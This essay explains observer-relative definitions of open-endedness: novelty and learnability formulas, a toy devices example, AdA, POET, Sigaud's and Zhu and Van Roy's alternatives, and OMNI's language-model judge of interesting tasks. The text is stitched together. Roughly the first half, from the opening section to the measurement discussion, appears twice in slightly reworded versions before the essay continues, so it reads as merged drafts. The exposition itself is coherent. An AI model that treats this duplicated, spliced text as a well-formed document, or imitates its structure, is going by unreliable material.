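# Human and AI Observers in Definitions of Open-Endedness

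## What "open-ended to an observer" means

Open-endedness is the property of a process that keeps producing new things and never settles into a final state. The usual example is biological evolution, and others are human science and technology. The word got its technical sense in artificial life, a field whose researchers study living systems by trying to build them in software, robots and chemistry. One of their oldest goals is a simulated evolution that keeps producing new things. Most attempts have converged on a fixed point or a repeating cycle, and Stepney (2021), in *Modelling and measuring open-endedness*, still called open-ended systems "a major and as yet unachieved goal" of the field.

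Machine-learning researchers later took up the word for systems that would go on acquiring skills or making discoveries with no endpoint. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, reported that more than 200 machine-learning papers used the term in 2022 and found very few attempts to define it. Artificial life researchers, by contrast, have proposed rival definitions for decades, several of which Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) list in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry (1995) required that a system's possible types far outnumber the individuals in any realistic population. Taylor (1999) required that its components keep evolving new forms rather than stop at some optimum, while Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues (2008) required the possibility of indefinite growth in complexity. A population that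 changed its forms forever without becoming more complex might meet Taylor's definition but not Ruiz-Mirazo's.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) defines a system as open-ended to an observer if and only if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. The observer could be a person, a company, a government or an AI model. Researchers have since begun to use AI models as observers, and a model and a person watching the same system can disagree about whether it is still open-ended.

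### Novelty and learnability

A *system* here is anything that produces a sequence of *artifacts* over time, such as a training run, an evolutionary search or a research lab. The *observer* builds a statistical model from the artifacts seen up to time $t$ and uses it to predict $X_T$, the artifact produced at a later time $T$. The *loss* $\ell(t,T)$ measures the error in that prediction.

Novelty holds the observer's knowledge still and looks ahead:

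$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Novelty requires that, for any moment $t$ and any artifact $T$ produced after it, there is a later artifact $T'$ that the observer, knowing only what they knew at $t$, would predict worse than $T$. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over whatever is random in the system, as if the observer could watch many identical copies of it. The system can go through dull stretches, but it can't produce an artifact so surprising that no later one is more so.

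Learnability holds the artifact still and lets the observer's knowledge grow:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The more of the earlier artifacts an observer has seen, the better it must predict any given artifact. This requirement is strict, so each additional artifact the observer sees must improve its predictions of every later one.

Hughes and colleagues give an informal example in which the system is a research lab, the artifacts are its papers, and the observer is a research student in the same field at another lab. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and today's particle physics much harder still, so the lab's work is novel to that student. The work is also learnable, because for a student who reads the papers in order, each paper makes the next less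 surprising. Hughes and colleagues set out to formalise Soros's aphorism that an open-ended system surprises people "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

Two imaginary television sets show why the definition needs both conditions. The noisy TV is a well-known problem in research on artificial curiosity, because an agent that seeks out whatever it cannot predict may end up watching static.

Suppose first that the TV shows uniform random noise. The observer gradually learns the noise distribution, so the TV is learnable. Once the observer's model matches the distribution, only chance remains, which the formula averages out, so the TV has no novelty left. Now suppose each frame is one random number with variance 1, the observer predicts future frames using the average of the frames so far, and the loss is the squared error. After $t$ frames, the expected loss is $1 + 1/t$, which is 2 after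 one frame, 1.1 after ten and 1.01 after a hundred. It keeps falling as $t$ grows, so the learnability condition holds. But at any given $t$ it is the same for every future frame. Taken literally, the formula therefore implies that the TV was never novel, even before the observer had finished learning.

Now suppose that somebody keeps switching the TV to a new channel, each with its own arbitrary distribution. The observer may be surprised at every switch. But the old channels give no information about the next one, so a longer history does not in general help the observer predict it, and the TV is not learnable.

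POET is a working system that satisfied both conditions, at least for a while. Each of its simulated agents trains in its own environment, and the environments evolve alongside the agents. Random mutation makes new environments hard to predict, but each mutation is small, so an environment's ancestry is a good guide to what it looks like now. Hughes and colleagues expect even POET to plateau once its agents can handle every terrain its encoding can express.

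### Where "interesting" went

People usually call a process open-ended if it stays interesting, but the word "interesting" appears in neither of the two formulas. Hughes and colleagues account for it through the observer's choice of loss. The interesting parts of an artifact are the features the observer has decided are worth learning to predict. The research student attends to a paper's method and ignores its font, so the student's loss counts errors about the method and gives no weight to errors about the font. A typographer reading the same papers might do the reverse, and would find nothing novel in them if the lab had used one typeface for thirty years.

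The definition therefore still contains a value judgement, in the loss $\ell$. The one restriction is that the observer must fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's real artifacts, make up a sequence that happened to be novel and learnable, and call the system open-ended because of that sequence.

### One system and several observers

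The following toy example is original and does not come from Hughes and colleagues. Suppose that artifact $T$ is a device with parts numbered 1 to $T$, so that each device has one more part than the last. An observer who has seen $t$ devices has met parts 1 to $t$, but can hold only $m$ parts in memory. The loss is the number of parts the observer fails to predict:

$$\ell(t,T)=T-\min(t,m)$$

Three observers try to predict device 25, once after seeing 15 devices and again after seeing 20. One is a machine with no memory limit, one is a person who can remember at most ten parts, and one is an expert who knew every part before the sequence began, so their loss is always 0.

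| Observer | Loss on device 25 after 15 devices | Loss on device 25 after 20 devices | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine without a memory limit | 10 | 5 | yes | yes |
| Person who can hold 10 parts | 15 | 15 | yes | fails from device 12 |
| Expert who knows every part | 0 | 0 | no | no |

The machine's loss drops by one with each device it sees, and there is always a bigger device to come, so the sequence is open-ended to the machine forever. The person keeps pace up to device 11. At device 12 an observer who has seen eleven devices should do better than one who has seen ten, but the person cannot hold the eleventh part, and the loss is 2 either way. From then on the devices go on getting more surprising to the person, who learns nothing further from them. To the expert nothing is ever a surprise. (The expert fails learnability too, for the slightly silly reason that a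 loss of 0 cannot fall.)

A system can therefore be open-ended to one observer but not to another. A stronger observer may keep learning after a weaker one has stopped, or may already know what the weaker one is still learning. For example, up to device 11, the person learns from every device, while the expert already knows them all.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the same point with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but cannot grasp the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them novel and can learn from them, so the system is open-ended to the student. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aerospace could analyse and understand the designs perfectly well but might find nothing novel in them. In this example the human is in the middle, but the definition does not guarantee that, and an AI observer could be less or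 more capable than a person. Hughes and colleagues also note that an artificial superhuman intelligence may have looser memory limits than people, and so may judge itself open-ended after people have stopped finding it so.

### Horizons and memory

The formulas cover infinite sequences, but no observer watches forever, so Hughes and colleagues give the observer a time horizon $\tau$. A system is finitely open-ended with horizon $\tau$ if the conditions hold for all $t$ and $T$ below $\tau$, and infinitely open-ended if they hold for every $\tau$. The toy sequence is finitely open-ended to the ten-part person, with a horizon of 12.

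"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" uses AdA as its real example. DeepMind trained this agent on an automatic curriculum drawn from 25 billion possible task variants in a simulated 3D world. A person who watches successive versions of AdA sees it pick up new abilities in an order that makes some sense. The novelty starts to level off after about a month of training, because the range of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network are both limited. The paper therefore puts AdA's horizon at about one month, and predicts that ten times more computation would almost certainly take it past the point where it counts as open-ended.

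The limit on AdA's open-endedness was in the system, but the limit can also be in the observer. The paper's example is a person who reads through a snapshot of Wikipedia in order of increasing complexity. For a long time the reading is open-ended. Every so often an article is harder to predict than anything before it, and earlier articles help with later ones because human knowledge is interconnected. Then the reader's memory fills up and they begin to forget. Someone who no longer remembers what a derivative is will struggle with the article on the chain rule, and having read more no longer helps. If the same person reads only about a narrow topic, such as elliptic curve cryptography, novelty fails instead, because there are few enough articles to understand them all.

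The paper applies the same reasoning to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of text and images. If a model learned from a fixed dataset, an observer who can model that dataset will eventually have nothing left to learn from its output. The model may still look open-ended to people if its subject is broad enough, because they forget earlier output. The paper acknowledges that the argument is weaker once developers retrain models on new data or feed them new context.

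People get round their memory limits by compressing what they know, and Hughes and colleagues attribute the open-endedness of human technology, as humans see it, to this compression. In the toy example, a person who learned to pack two parts into each memory slot could hold twenty, and learnability would first fail at device 22 instead of device 12. They also restate the whole definition in terms of compression. The observer encodes artifacts as strings of bits, in a way that depends on the history seen so far. Novelty then means that, for a fixed history, some later artifact always has a longer encoding, and learnability means that a longer history shortens the encoding of any given later artifact. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions.

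They concede that learnability as written is rather strict, and they offer a version with some tolerance:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{P}\big(\ell(t',T)\ge \ell(t,T)\big)<\delta$$

Here more history must help with high probability. The accepted chance of failure, $\delta$, can be constant or vary with the three times. This allows for an occasional unlucky forecast, but the condition still fails for the ten-part person, because extra history never helps them once ten parts are in memory.

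The paper calls this version a weaker notion, but some cases, such as the static-filled TV, pass the strict test and fail this one. Seeing one more frame improves the average forecast very slightly, but on any particular frame the better-informed forecast is nearly as likely to be further off as closer, so the probability of failure is near one half. Anyone who wants to test a system with real people will have to decide first which version they mean.

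### Observers inside the system

The formulas allow a system to be its own observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a person who has a series of Eureka moments, each of which surprises the person and helps lead to the next. They use the term *proxy observer* when feedback from this self-observation improves the system. Their technical example is AlphaGo, a Go program that improved by playing against itself.

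Developers can also deliberately install a proxy observer inside the system to steer it towards artifacts that the true observer, outside, will find novel and learnable. Older systems used a simple statistic for this, such as an agent's error in predicting its own reward. The paper now favours a foundation model, on the grounds that training on vast amounts of human data has taught it something of what people find interesting.

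A proxy is a strange sort of observer by the paper's own rules, because its whole job is to intervene on the system and the paper requires that an observer cannot. A proxy's loss is therefore a component of the system, and judging whether the system, proxy included, is open-ended still requires an observer outside it. The toy example shows how a proxy's loss can keep improving after the person it serves stops benefiting, without any malfunction. Suppose the machine with unlimited memory is the proxy and chooses devices on behalf of the person who can hold ten parts. The machine's loss falls with every device, but the person gets nothing more out of the sequence after device 11, and no number inside the system would reveal this.

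### An earlier definition without learnability

Sigaud and colleagues had already tied open-endedness to an observer in 2023. In their definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time $t$, the process generates at some later time a token that is new from the observer's perspective. A token is what Hughes and colleagues call an artifact. The observer can be a person whose judgement nobody can inspect, or an algorithm with a built-in measure of novelty.

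If there is always another new token, the number of distinct tokens has no upper bound. A process with a finite number of possible tokens therefore cannot be open-ended, however large that number is. Even if each of AdA's 25 billion task variants counted as a token, the process would not qualify.

The definition sets a low bar in other respects, as the paper acknowledges. An observer with a weak notion of novelty would count it as open-ended to set the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and so on. The same is true of asking a robot to go a little faster each time while its speed approaches a maximum it never reaches. The paper suggests relying on more demanding observers, who require a new token to be substantially or interestingly new, or looking for processes that generate new kinds of goals as well as new goals.

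Learnability and a predictive notion of novelty deal with some of these cases directly. An observer who has watched someone count to 6 can predict 7 and everything after it, so under the 2024 definition from Hughes and colleagues, counting stops being novel as soon as the observer spots the rule. Static is a harder case for the 2023 definition from Sigaud and colleagues. Each frame differs from all earlier frames, so an observer who compared them pixel by pixel would have to call the process open-ended. The 2024 definition can rule static out, but it requires a much more demanding kind of novelty, in which surprises always exceed the earlier ones. A painter who produces one picture a year, all equally surprising, would meet the 2023 definition but not the 2024 one. Plenty of people would call the painter's career open-ended, so it isn't obvious that the stricter definition is better here.

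Neither group's definition can be tested conclusively because, as Sigaud and colleagues point out, one would have to wait forever. They propose instead to plot the number of new goals an agent has found over time and extrapolate. The agent counts as open-ended if the curve keeps climbing, even logarithmically, but not if it flattens towards a constant. Someone still has to decide which goals count as new.

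### Can anyone measure it objectively?

If open-endedness depends on the observer, one may worry that nobody can make an objective claim about whether any system is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues raise this objection to their own account and connect it with arguments by Stanley and Soros (2016) and Stepney and Hickinbotham (2023).

Stepney and Hickinbotham studied an arms race against parasites in Stringmol, a simulated chemistry. According to the *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024), they began with general measures of evolutionary activity and then built measures specific to the innovations that had appeared. They concluded that researchers will need this second, tailor-made step wherever open-endedness is involved. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, restates the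 problem: most definitions require researchers to choose the dimensions of analysis beforehand, but open-ended systems generate novelty along dimensions that nobody can fully anticipate.

The observer must fix the loss in advance. This prevents them from adjusting it to suit the results, but it also means they miss any kind of novelty they did not think of. A loss that covered every detail of every artifact, down to the pixel, would miss nothing new, but it would count fonts and static as much as methods and no longer reflect what anyone is interested in. I know of no choice that avoids both problems.

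## What "open-ended to an observer" means

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new things and never settles into a final state. Biological evolution is the usual example, and human science and technology are others. The term got its technical sense in artificial life, a field that studies living systems by trying to build them in software, robots and chemistry. One of the field's oldest aims is a simulated evolution that keeps producing new things. Most attempts have ended in a fixed state or a repeating cycle, and Stepney (2021), in *Modelling and measuring open-endedness*, still called building such systems "a major and as yet unachieved goal" of the field.

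Machine-learning researchers later used the word for systems that would keep acquiring skills or making discoveries without end. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 200 machine-learning papers used the term in 2022 and that very few attempts had been made to define it. Artificial life, by contrast, has many competing definitions, and *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) lists several going back decades. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry (1995) required a system whose possible types far outnumber the individuals in any realistic population. Taylor (1999) required the components to keep evolving new forms rather than stop at some optimum, while Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues (2008) required the possibility of indefinite growth in complexity. A population that kept changing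 its forms forever without becoming more complex might meet Taylor's definition but not Ruiz-Mirazo's.

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind define a system as open-ended from the perspective of an observer if and only if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. The observer can be a person, a company, a government or an AI model. Researchers have since begun to use AI models as observers, and a model and a person watching the same system can disagree about whether it is still open-ended.

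### Novelty and learnability

A *system* is whatever produces a sequence of *artifacts* over time, such as a training run, an evolutionary search or a research lab. The *observer* builds a statistical model from the artifacts up to time $t$ and uses it to predict a later artifact $X_T$. The *loss* $\ell(t,T)$ measures how inaccurate that prediction is.

Novelty holds the observer's knowledge still and looks ahead:

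$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Novelty requires that for any moment $t$ and any later artifact $T$, there is a still later artifact $T'$ that the observer, knowing only what they knew at $t$, would predict even worse. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the randomness in the system, as if the observer could watch many identical copies of it. Novelty allows dull stretches, but every artifact must eventually be followed by a more surprising one.

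Learnability holds the artifact still and lets the observer's knowledge grow:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Each additional artifact an observer sees must improve the observer's predictions of every later artifact.

Hughes and colleagues give an informal example in which the system is a research lab, the artifacts are its papers, and the observer is a research student in the same field at another lab. The papers are novel because a student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and today's particle physics far harder still. Reading the lab's papers in order makes each one easier to predict, so they are also learnable. Their paper formalises Lisa Soros's aphorism that an open-ended system surprises people "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

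Two imaginary televisions show why the definition needs both conditions. The noisy TV is a well-known problem in research on artificial curiosity, because an agent that seeks out whatever it cannot predict may end up watching static.

Suppose first that the TV shows uniform random noise. The observer gradually learns the distribution the noise comes from, so the TV is learnable. Once the observer's model matches the distribution, the only remaining error is due to chance, which the formula averages out, so the TV is no longer novel. For example, let each frame be one random number with variance 1, let the observer predict the average of the frames so far, and let the loss be the squared error. After $t$ frames, the expected loss is $1 + 1/t$, which is 2 after one frame, 1.1 after ten and 1.01 after a hundred. The loss keeps falling as $t$ grows, so the learnability condition holds. But for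 a given $t$ it is the same for every future frame, so by the letter of the formula this TV was never novel, even while the observer was still learning.

Now suppose somebody keeps switching the TV to a new channel, each with its own arbitrary distribution. Each switch may surprise the observer. But the old channels are unrelated to the next one, so a longer history doesn't generally help the observer predict what comes next, and the TV is not learnable.

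POET is a working system that satisfied both conditions, at least for a while. Each simulated agent trains in its own environment, and the environments evolve alongside the agents. Random mutation makes new environments hard to foresee, but each mutation is small, so an environment's ancestry is a good guide to what it looks like now. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to plateau once its agents can handle every possible terrain.

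### Where "interesting" went

People usually call a process open-ended if it stays interesting, but neither formula includes that word. Hughes and colleagues place interestingness in the observer's choice of loss: the interesting parts of an artifact are the features the observer has decided are worth learning to predict. The research student cares about a paper's method and ignores its font, so the student's loss counts errors about the method but not the font. A typographer might do the reverse, and would find nothing novel in the papers if the lab had used one typeface for thirty years.

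The definition therefore still contains a value judgement, inside the loss $\ell$. The observer must fix this loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could discard the real artifacts, make up a novel and learnable sequence, and call the system open-ended because of it.

### One system and several observers

The following toy example is original and does not come from Hughes and colleagues. Suppose that artifact $T$ is a device with parts numbered 1 to $T$, so that each device has one more part than the last. An observer who has seen $t$ devices has met parts 1 to $t$, but can hold only $m$ parts in memory. The loss is the number of parts the observer fails to predict:

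$$\ell(t,T)=T-\min(t,m)$$

Three observers try to predict device 25, once after seeing 15 devices and again after seeing 20. One is a machine with no memory limit, one is a person who can remember ten parts, and one is an expert who knew every part before the sequence began, so their loss is always 0.

| Observer | Loss on device 25 after 15 devices | Loss on device 25 after 20 devices | Novel? | Learnable? |
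|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine without a memory limit | 10 | 5 | yes | yes |
| Person who can hold 10 parts | 15 | 15 | yes | fails from device 12 |
| Expert who knows every part | 0 | 0 | no | no |

The machine's loss drops by one with each device it sees, and there is always a bigger device to come, so the sequence is open-ended to the machine forever. The person keeps pace up to device 11. At device 12 an observer who has seen eleven devices should do better than one who has seen ten, but the person cannot hold the eleventh part, and the loss is 2 either way. From then on the devices go on getting more surprising to the person, who learns nothing further from them. To the expert nothing is ever a surprise. (The expert fails learnability too, for the slightly silly reason that a loss of 0 cannot fall.)

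Whether a system is open-ended to one observer therefore doesn't determine whether it is open-ended to another, stronger or weaker. A stronger observer may keep learning after a weaker one has stopped, or may find nothing new in a sequence the weaker one still learns from. Up to device 11, the person learns from every device, while the expert already knows them all.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the same point with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but can't grasp the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them novel and can learn from them, so the system is open-ended to the student. A superintelligent alien who knows a vast amount about aerospace might find nothing novel in them, though it could analyse and understand them. The human falls between the other two observers in this example, but the definition doesn't guarantee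 that position, and an AI observer could fall on either side of a person. Hughes and colleagues note that an artificial superhuman intelligence may have looser memory limits than people, and so may judge itself open-ended after people have stopped finding it so.

### Horizons and memory

The formulas cover infinite sequences, but no observer watches forever, so Hughes and colleagues give the observer a time horizon $\tau$. A system is finitely open-ended with horizon $\tau$ if the conditions hold for all $t$ and $T$ below $\tau$, and infinitely open-ended if they hold no matter how large $\tau$ is. The toy sequence is finitely open-ended to the ten-part person, with a horizon of 12.

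"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" uses AdA as a real example. DeepMind trained this agent in a simulated 3D world, on an automatic curriculum drawn from 25 billion possible task variants. A person watching successive versions of AdA sees it gain new abilities in an order that makes some sense. After about a month of training, the novelty starts to level off because the range of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network are both limited. The paper estimates that AdA is open-ended for about a month of training, and that it would almost certainly stop being open-ended with ten times more computation.

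AdA's open-endedness was limited by the system, but it can also be limited by the observer. The paper's example is a person who reads through a snapshot of Wikipedia in order of increasing complexity. For a long time the reading is open-ended. Every so often an article is harder to predict than any before it, and because human knowledge is connected, earlier articles help with later ones. Then the reader's memory fills up and they begin to forget. Someone who no longer remembers what a derivative is will struggle with the article on the chain rule, and having read more no longer helps. If the same reader keeps to a narrow topic such as elliptic curve cryptography, there are few enough articles to understand them all, and after that nothing is novel.

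The paper applies similar reasoning to foundation models, the large models trained on broad collections of text and images that now underlie most AI systems. If a model learned from a fixed dataset, an observer who can model that dataset will eventually have nothing left to learn from the model's output. Such a model may still look open-ended to people when the subject is broad enough, because they forget what they have seen. According to the paper, the argument is weaker once developers retrain models on new data or give them new context.

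People get around their memory limits by compressing what they know, and Hughes and colleagues think that the open-endedness of human technology, as humans see it, relies on this. In the toy example, a person who learned to pack two parts into each memory slot could hold twenty parts, and learnability would first fail at device 22, ten devices later than before. They also restate the whole definition in terms of compression. In this version, the observer encodes artifacts as strings of bits, in a way that depends on the history seen so far. Novelty means that, for a fixed history, some later artifact always has a longer encoding, and learnability means that a longer history shortens the encoding of any given later artifact. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions.

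They concede that learnability as written is rather strict, and they offer a version with some tolerance:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{P}\big(\ell(t',T)\ge \ell(t,T)\big)<\delta$$

Here more history has to help with high probability, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure, which can be constant or vary with the three times. This allows for an occasional unlucky forecast, but it makes no difference for the person who can hold only ten parts in memory, because extra history never helps them once their memory is full.

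The paper calls it a weaker notion, but some cases pass the strict test and fail this one. With the static-filled TV, for example, one more frame slightly improves the average forecast, but on any particular frame the better-informed forecast is nearly as likely to be further off as closer, so the probability of failure is near one half. Anyone testing a system with real people will have to decide which version they mean before they start.

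### Observers inside the system

The formulas allow a system to be its own observer. Hughes and colleagues mention a person who has a series of Eureka moments, each of which surprises them and helps them reach the next. When feedback from this self-observation improves the system, they speak of a *proxy observer*. Their technical example is AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing against itself.

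Developers can also deliberately build a proxy observer into the system to steer it towards artifacts that the true observer, outside the system, will find novel and learnable. In older systems the proxy was a simple statistic, such as the error in an agent's forecasts of reward. The paper now favours a foundation model, on the grounds that a model trained on vast amounts of human data has picked up something of what people find interesting.

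The paper requires that an observer not intervene on the system, but a proxy exists to intervene. A proxy's loss is therefore a component of the system, and deciding whether the system, proxy included, is open-ended still requires an observer outside it. The toy example shows that the results for a proxy and an outside observer can differ even when the proxy works as intended. Suppose the machine with unlimited memory is the proxy and chooses devices on behalf of the person who can hold ten parts. The machine's loss falls with every device, even long after the person has stopped learning, and no number inside the system would reveal this.

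### An earlier definition without learnability

Sigaud and colleagues had already tied open-endedness to an observer in 2023. Under their definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time $t$, the process generates a token at some later time that is new to that observer. A token is what Hughes and colleagues call an artifact. The observer can be a person whose judgement nobody can inspect, or an algorithm with a built-in measure of novelty.

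If there must always be another new token, a process with a finite number of distinct tokens cannot be open-ended, however large that number is. AdA's 25 billion task variants, taken as the tokens, would not be enough.

In other respects the definition is easy to satisfy, as the authors admit. Setting the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3 and so on is open-ended to an observer with a weak notion of novelty. So is asking a robot to go slightly faster each time while its speed approaches a maximum it never reaches. They suggest relying on more demanding observers, who require a new token to be substantially or interestingly new, or looking for processes that generate new kinds of goals as well as new goals.

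An observer who has watched someone count to 6 can predict 7 and every number after it, so under the 2024 definition by Hughes and colleagues, which bases novelty on prediction, counting stops being novel once the observer spots the rule. Static is a harder case for the 2023 definition by Sigaud and colleagues. Each frame differs from all earlier frames, so an observer who compared them pixel by pixel would have to call the process open-ended. The 2024 definition can rule static out, but it requires a much more demanding kind of novelty, in which new surprises must always exceed earlier ones. A painter who produces one picture a year, each exactly as surprising as the last, would therefore meet the 2023 definition but not the 2024 one. Many people would call the painter's career open-ended, so the stricter definition isn't obviously better here.

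No one can test either definition conclusively because, as Sigaud and colleagues point out, one would have to wait forever. They propose plotting the number of new goals an agent has found over time and extrapolating. They would count the process as open-ended if the curve keeps climbing, even logarithmically, but not if it flattens towards a constant. This test still requires someone to decide which goals count as new.

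### Can anyone measure it objectively?

If whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer, it may seem that nobody can make an objective claim about any system's open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues raise this objection to their own definition and connect it with arguments by Stanley and Soros (2016) and Stepney and Hickinbotham (2023).

Stepney and Hickinbotham studied an arms race against parasites in Stringmol, a simulated chemistry. According to *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024), they began with general measures of evolutionary activity and then turned to measures specific to some of the innovations they had seen. They argue that researchers will need such tailored measures wherever open-endedness is involved. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, restates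 the problem: most definitions require researchers to choose the dimensions of analysis beforehand, while open-ended systems generate novelty along dimensions that nobody can fully anticipate.

Requiring the observer to fix the loss in advance stops them from adjusting it later to suit the results, but it also means they miss any kind of novelty they did not think of. An observer could avoid this by choosing a loss that covers every detail of every artifact, down to the last pixel. But that loss would give fonts and static as much weight as methods, so it would no longer reflect what anyone is interested in.

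Hughes and colleagues answer that once the observer is fixed, whether a sequence is open-ended to that observer is a matter of fact, which people can study with theorems and experiments. If the observers are people, an experimenter can measure how well they predict the system. Hughes and colleagues also suggest asking people to rate novelty and learnability, using a language model as the judge, or fitting a standard prediction algorithm to the artifacts as they arrive.

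That seems right, but people are not a single observer, and two readers with different memories will stop finding Wikipedia open-ended at different points. One case in which a longer history leads to worse forecasts on average refutes learnability, but no finite record can refute novelty, since a less predictable artifact may still appear. No finite record can confirm either condition, so an experimenter can at best establish that a system has been open-ended so far, to the observers tested and under the loss used.

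Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, propose a definition with no observer, which would avoid this difficulty. They object that novelty and learnability do not show whether an agent is getting better at anything. The objection applies to the toy example, where the devices get bigger but nobody has claimed that they work. Sigaud and colleagues name the same gap as the main limitation of their own definition. Zhu and Van Roy work with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward without knowing beforehand which actions give high rewards. Their central quantity, the *bit-equivalent* of a level of reward, is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action with that expected reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose bit-equivalent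 grows, on average, in proportion to time.

With eight actions to choose from, naming the best one takes at most three bits, so the growth has to stop. For contrast, they construct the "insatiable linear bandit", which amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value that averages −1. The agent may turn on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. Only about one switch in six has a positive value, so turning them on blindly usually gives a negative total. The agent has to find the good ones, and there are always more to find. An agent that considers only the first ten switches can never get past ten bits, much like the person who can hold only ten parts.

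This definition is more precise, but so far it covers only bandit problems, and it still implicitly depends on an observer. Someone chose the reward, just as someone chose the loss. Zhu and Van Roy also compute information relative to a probability distribution that represents the designer's uncertainty before the agent starts. A designer who already knew the value of every switch would have nothing left to learn, and would find the insatiable bandit as uninteresting as the alien found the aircraft.

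In their other answer, Hughes and colleagues keep the observer and hope that observers will agree. They treat it as an open question whether all "reasonable" observers would judge the same systems to be open-ended. But they argue that if reasonable observers are those whose predictions eventually follow something close to Solomonoff induction, they will eventually agree on which systems are open-ended. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that dates from 1960 and that no real computer can carry out in full. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and forecasts accordingly.

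Even for ideal predictors, this holds only if they share a loss. The student and the typographer could have identical beliefs about the lab's next paper and still disagree about whether the lab is open-ended, because the student's loss depends on predicting its methods and the typographer's on predicting its fonts.

Limited memory is a bigger obstacle to agreement. In the toy example, once more than ten devices have gone by, the person's loss exceeds the unlimited machine's by $t-10$, which is 10 after twenty devices and 90 after a hundred. The person's predictions fall steadily further behind the ideal. If such a person counts as a reasonable observer, the agreement never comes; otherwise, it leaves out everyone with a human memory. Computers also have limited memory, and one with room for a million parts stops learning at device 1,000,002. But that limit is so distant that, over any stretch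 of the sequence a person could live to see, large machines could agree that the sequence was open-ended long after every human observer had stopped learning from it.

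## A language model as a stand-in for human interest: OMNI and OMNI-EPIC

Hughes and colleagues favour a foundation model as the proxy observer. A year before their paper, *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) had already tried this, using a language model to decide which tasks a learning agent should practise next. The name, short for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness", implies that the language model captures what humans find interesting, a claim that needs testing.

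### Learnable but trivial

The agents in OMNI learn by reinforcement learning, which means learning through trial, error and reward. A rich simulated world offers endless tasks, most of them far too hard for the agent at any given moment. One established solution is to train the agent mainly on tasks where its success rate is changing. This change is called *learning progress*, and using it to choose tasks steers the agent away from those it has mastered and those it can't yet learn.

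Learning progress doesn't steer an agent away from tasks that are learnable but pointless. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. Because the agent improves at each one, the measure keeps selecting these tasks. This is the equivalent of the noisy TV problem for agents that seek out what they can learn.

Earlier researchers wrote formulas for novelty, diversity or curiosity, but their agents often scored well without doing anything interesting, for example by producing many solutions that differed only superficially. Zhang and colleagues instead used a language model trained on human writing to judge what was interesting.

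### How OMNI chooses the next task

At regular intervals OMNI tests the agent on every task and corrects the success rate for luck. If $t_{eval}$ is the agent's success rate and $t_{rdn}$ is the rate that random actions achieve, the corrected rate is

$$t_{norm}=\frac{t_{eval}-t_{rdn}}{1-t_{rdn}}$$

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on a task that random actions solve 20% of the time gets 0.5. OMNI then keeps two running averages for each task. At every test, $p_{recent}$ moves a tenth of the way towards the newest corrected rate, and $p_{gradual}$ moves a tenth of the way towards $p_{recent}$. A gap between them means that performance has changed lately. Learning progress is the size of that gap after a function $f$ has rescaled both averages:

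$$LP=|f(p_{recent})-f(p_{gradual})|,\qquad f(p)=\frac{0.9\,p}{p+0.1\,(1-2p)}$$

The function magnifies changes in low success rates. A rise from 0 to 0.1 counts as 0.5, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as about 0.015. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a falling success rate also counts, so the agent returns to skills it is forgetting. Tasks with the most learning progress get most of the training.

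OMNI then uses a language model to sort tasks into interesting and boring ones. It starts a list of interesting tasks with the one the agent succeeds at most often. It gives the model this list as things the agent can do and asks which of the remaining tasks are boring. It sets those aside, adds the remaining task with the highest success rate to the list, and repeats until every task has a label. For instance, if the agent is best at collecting wood, the model labels collecting two to ten pieces of wood as boring, and the next task to join the list might be placing a table.

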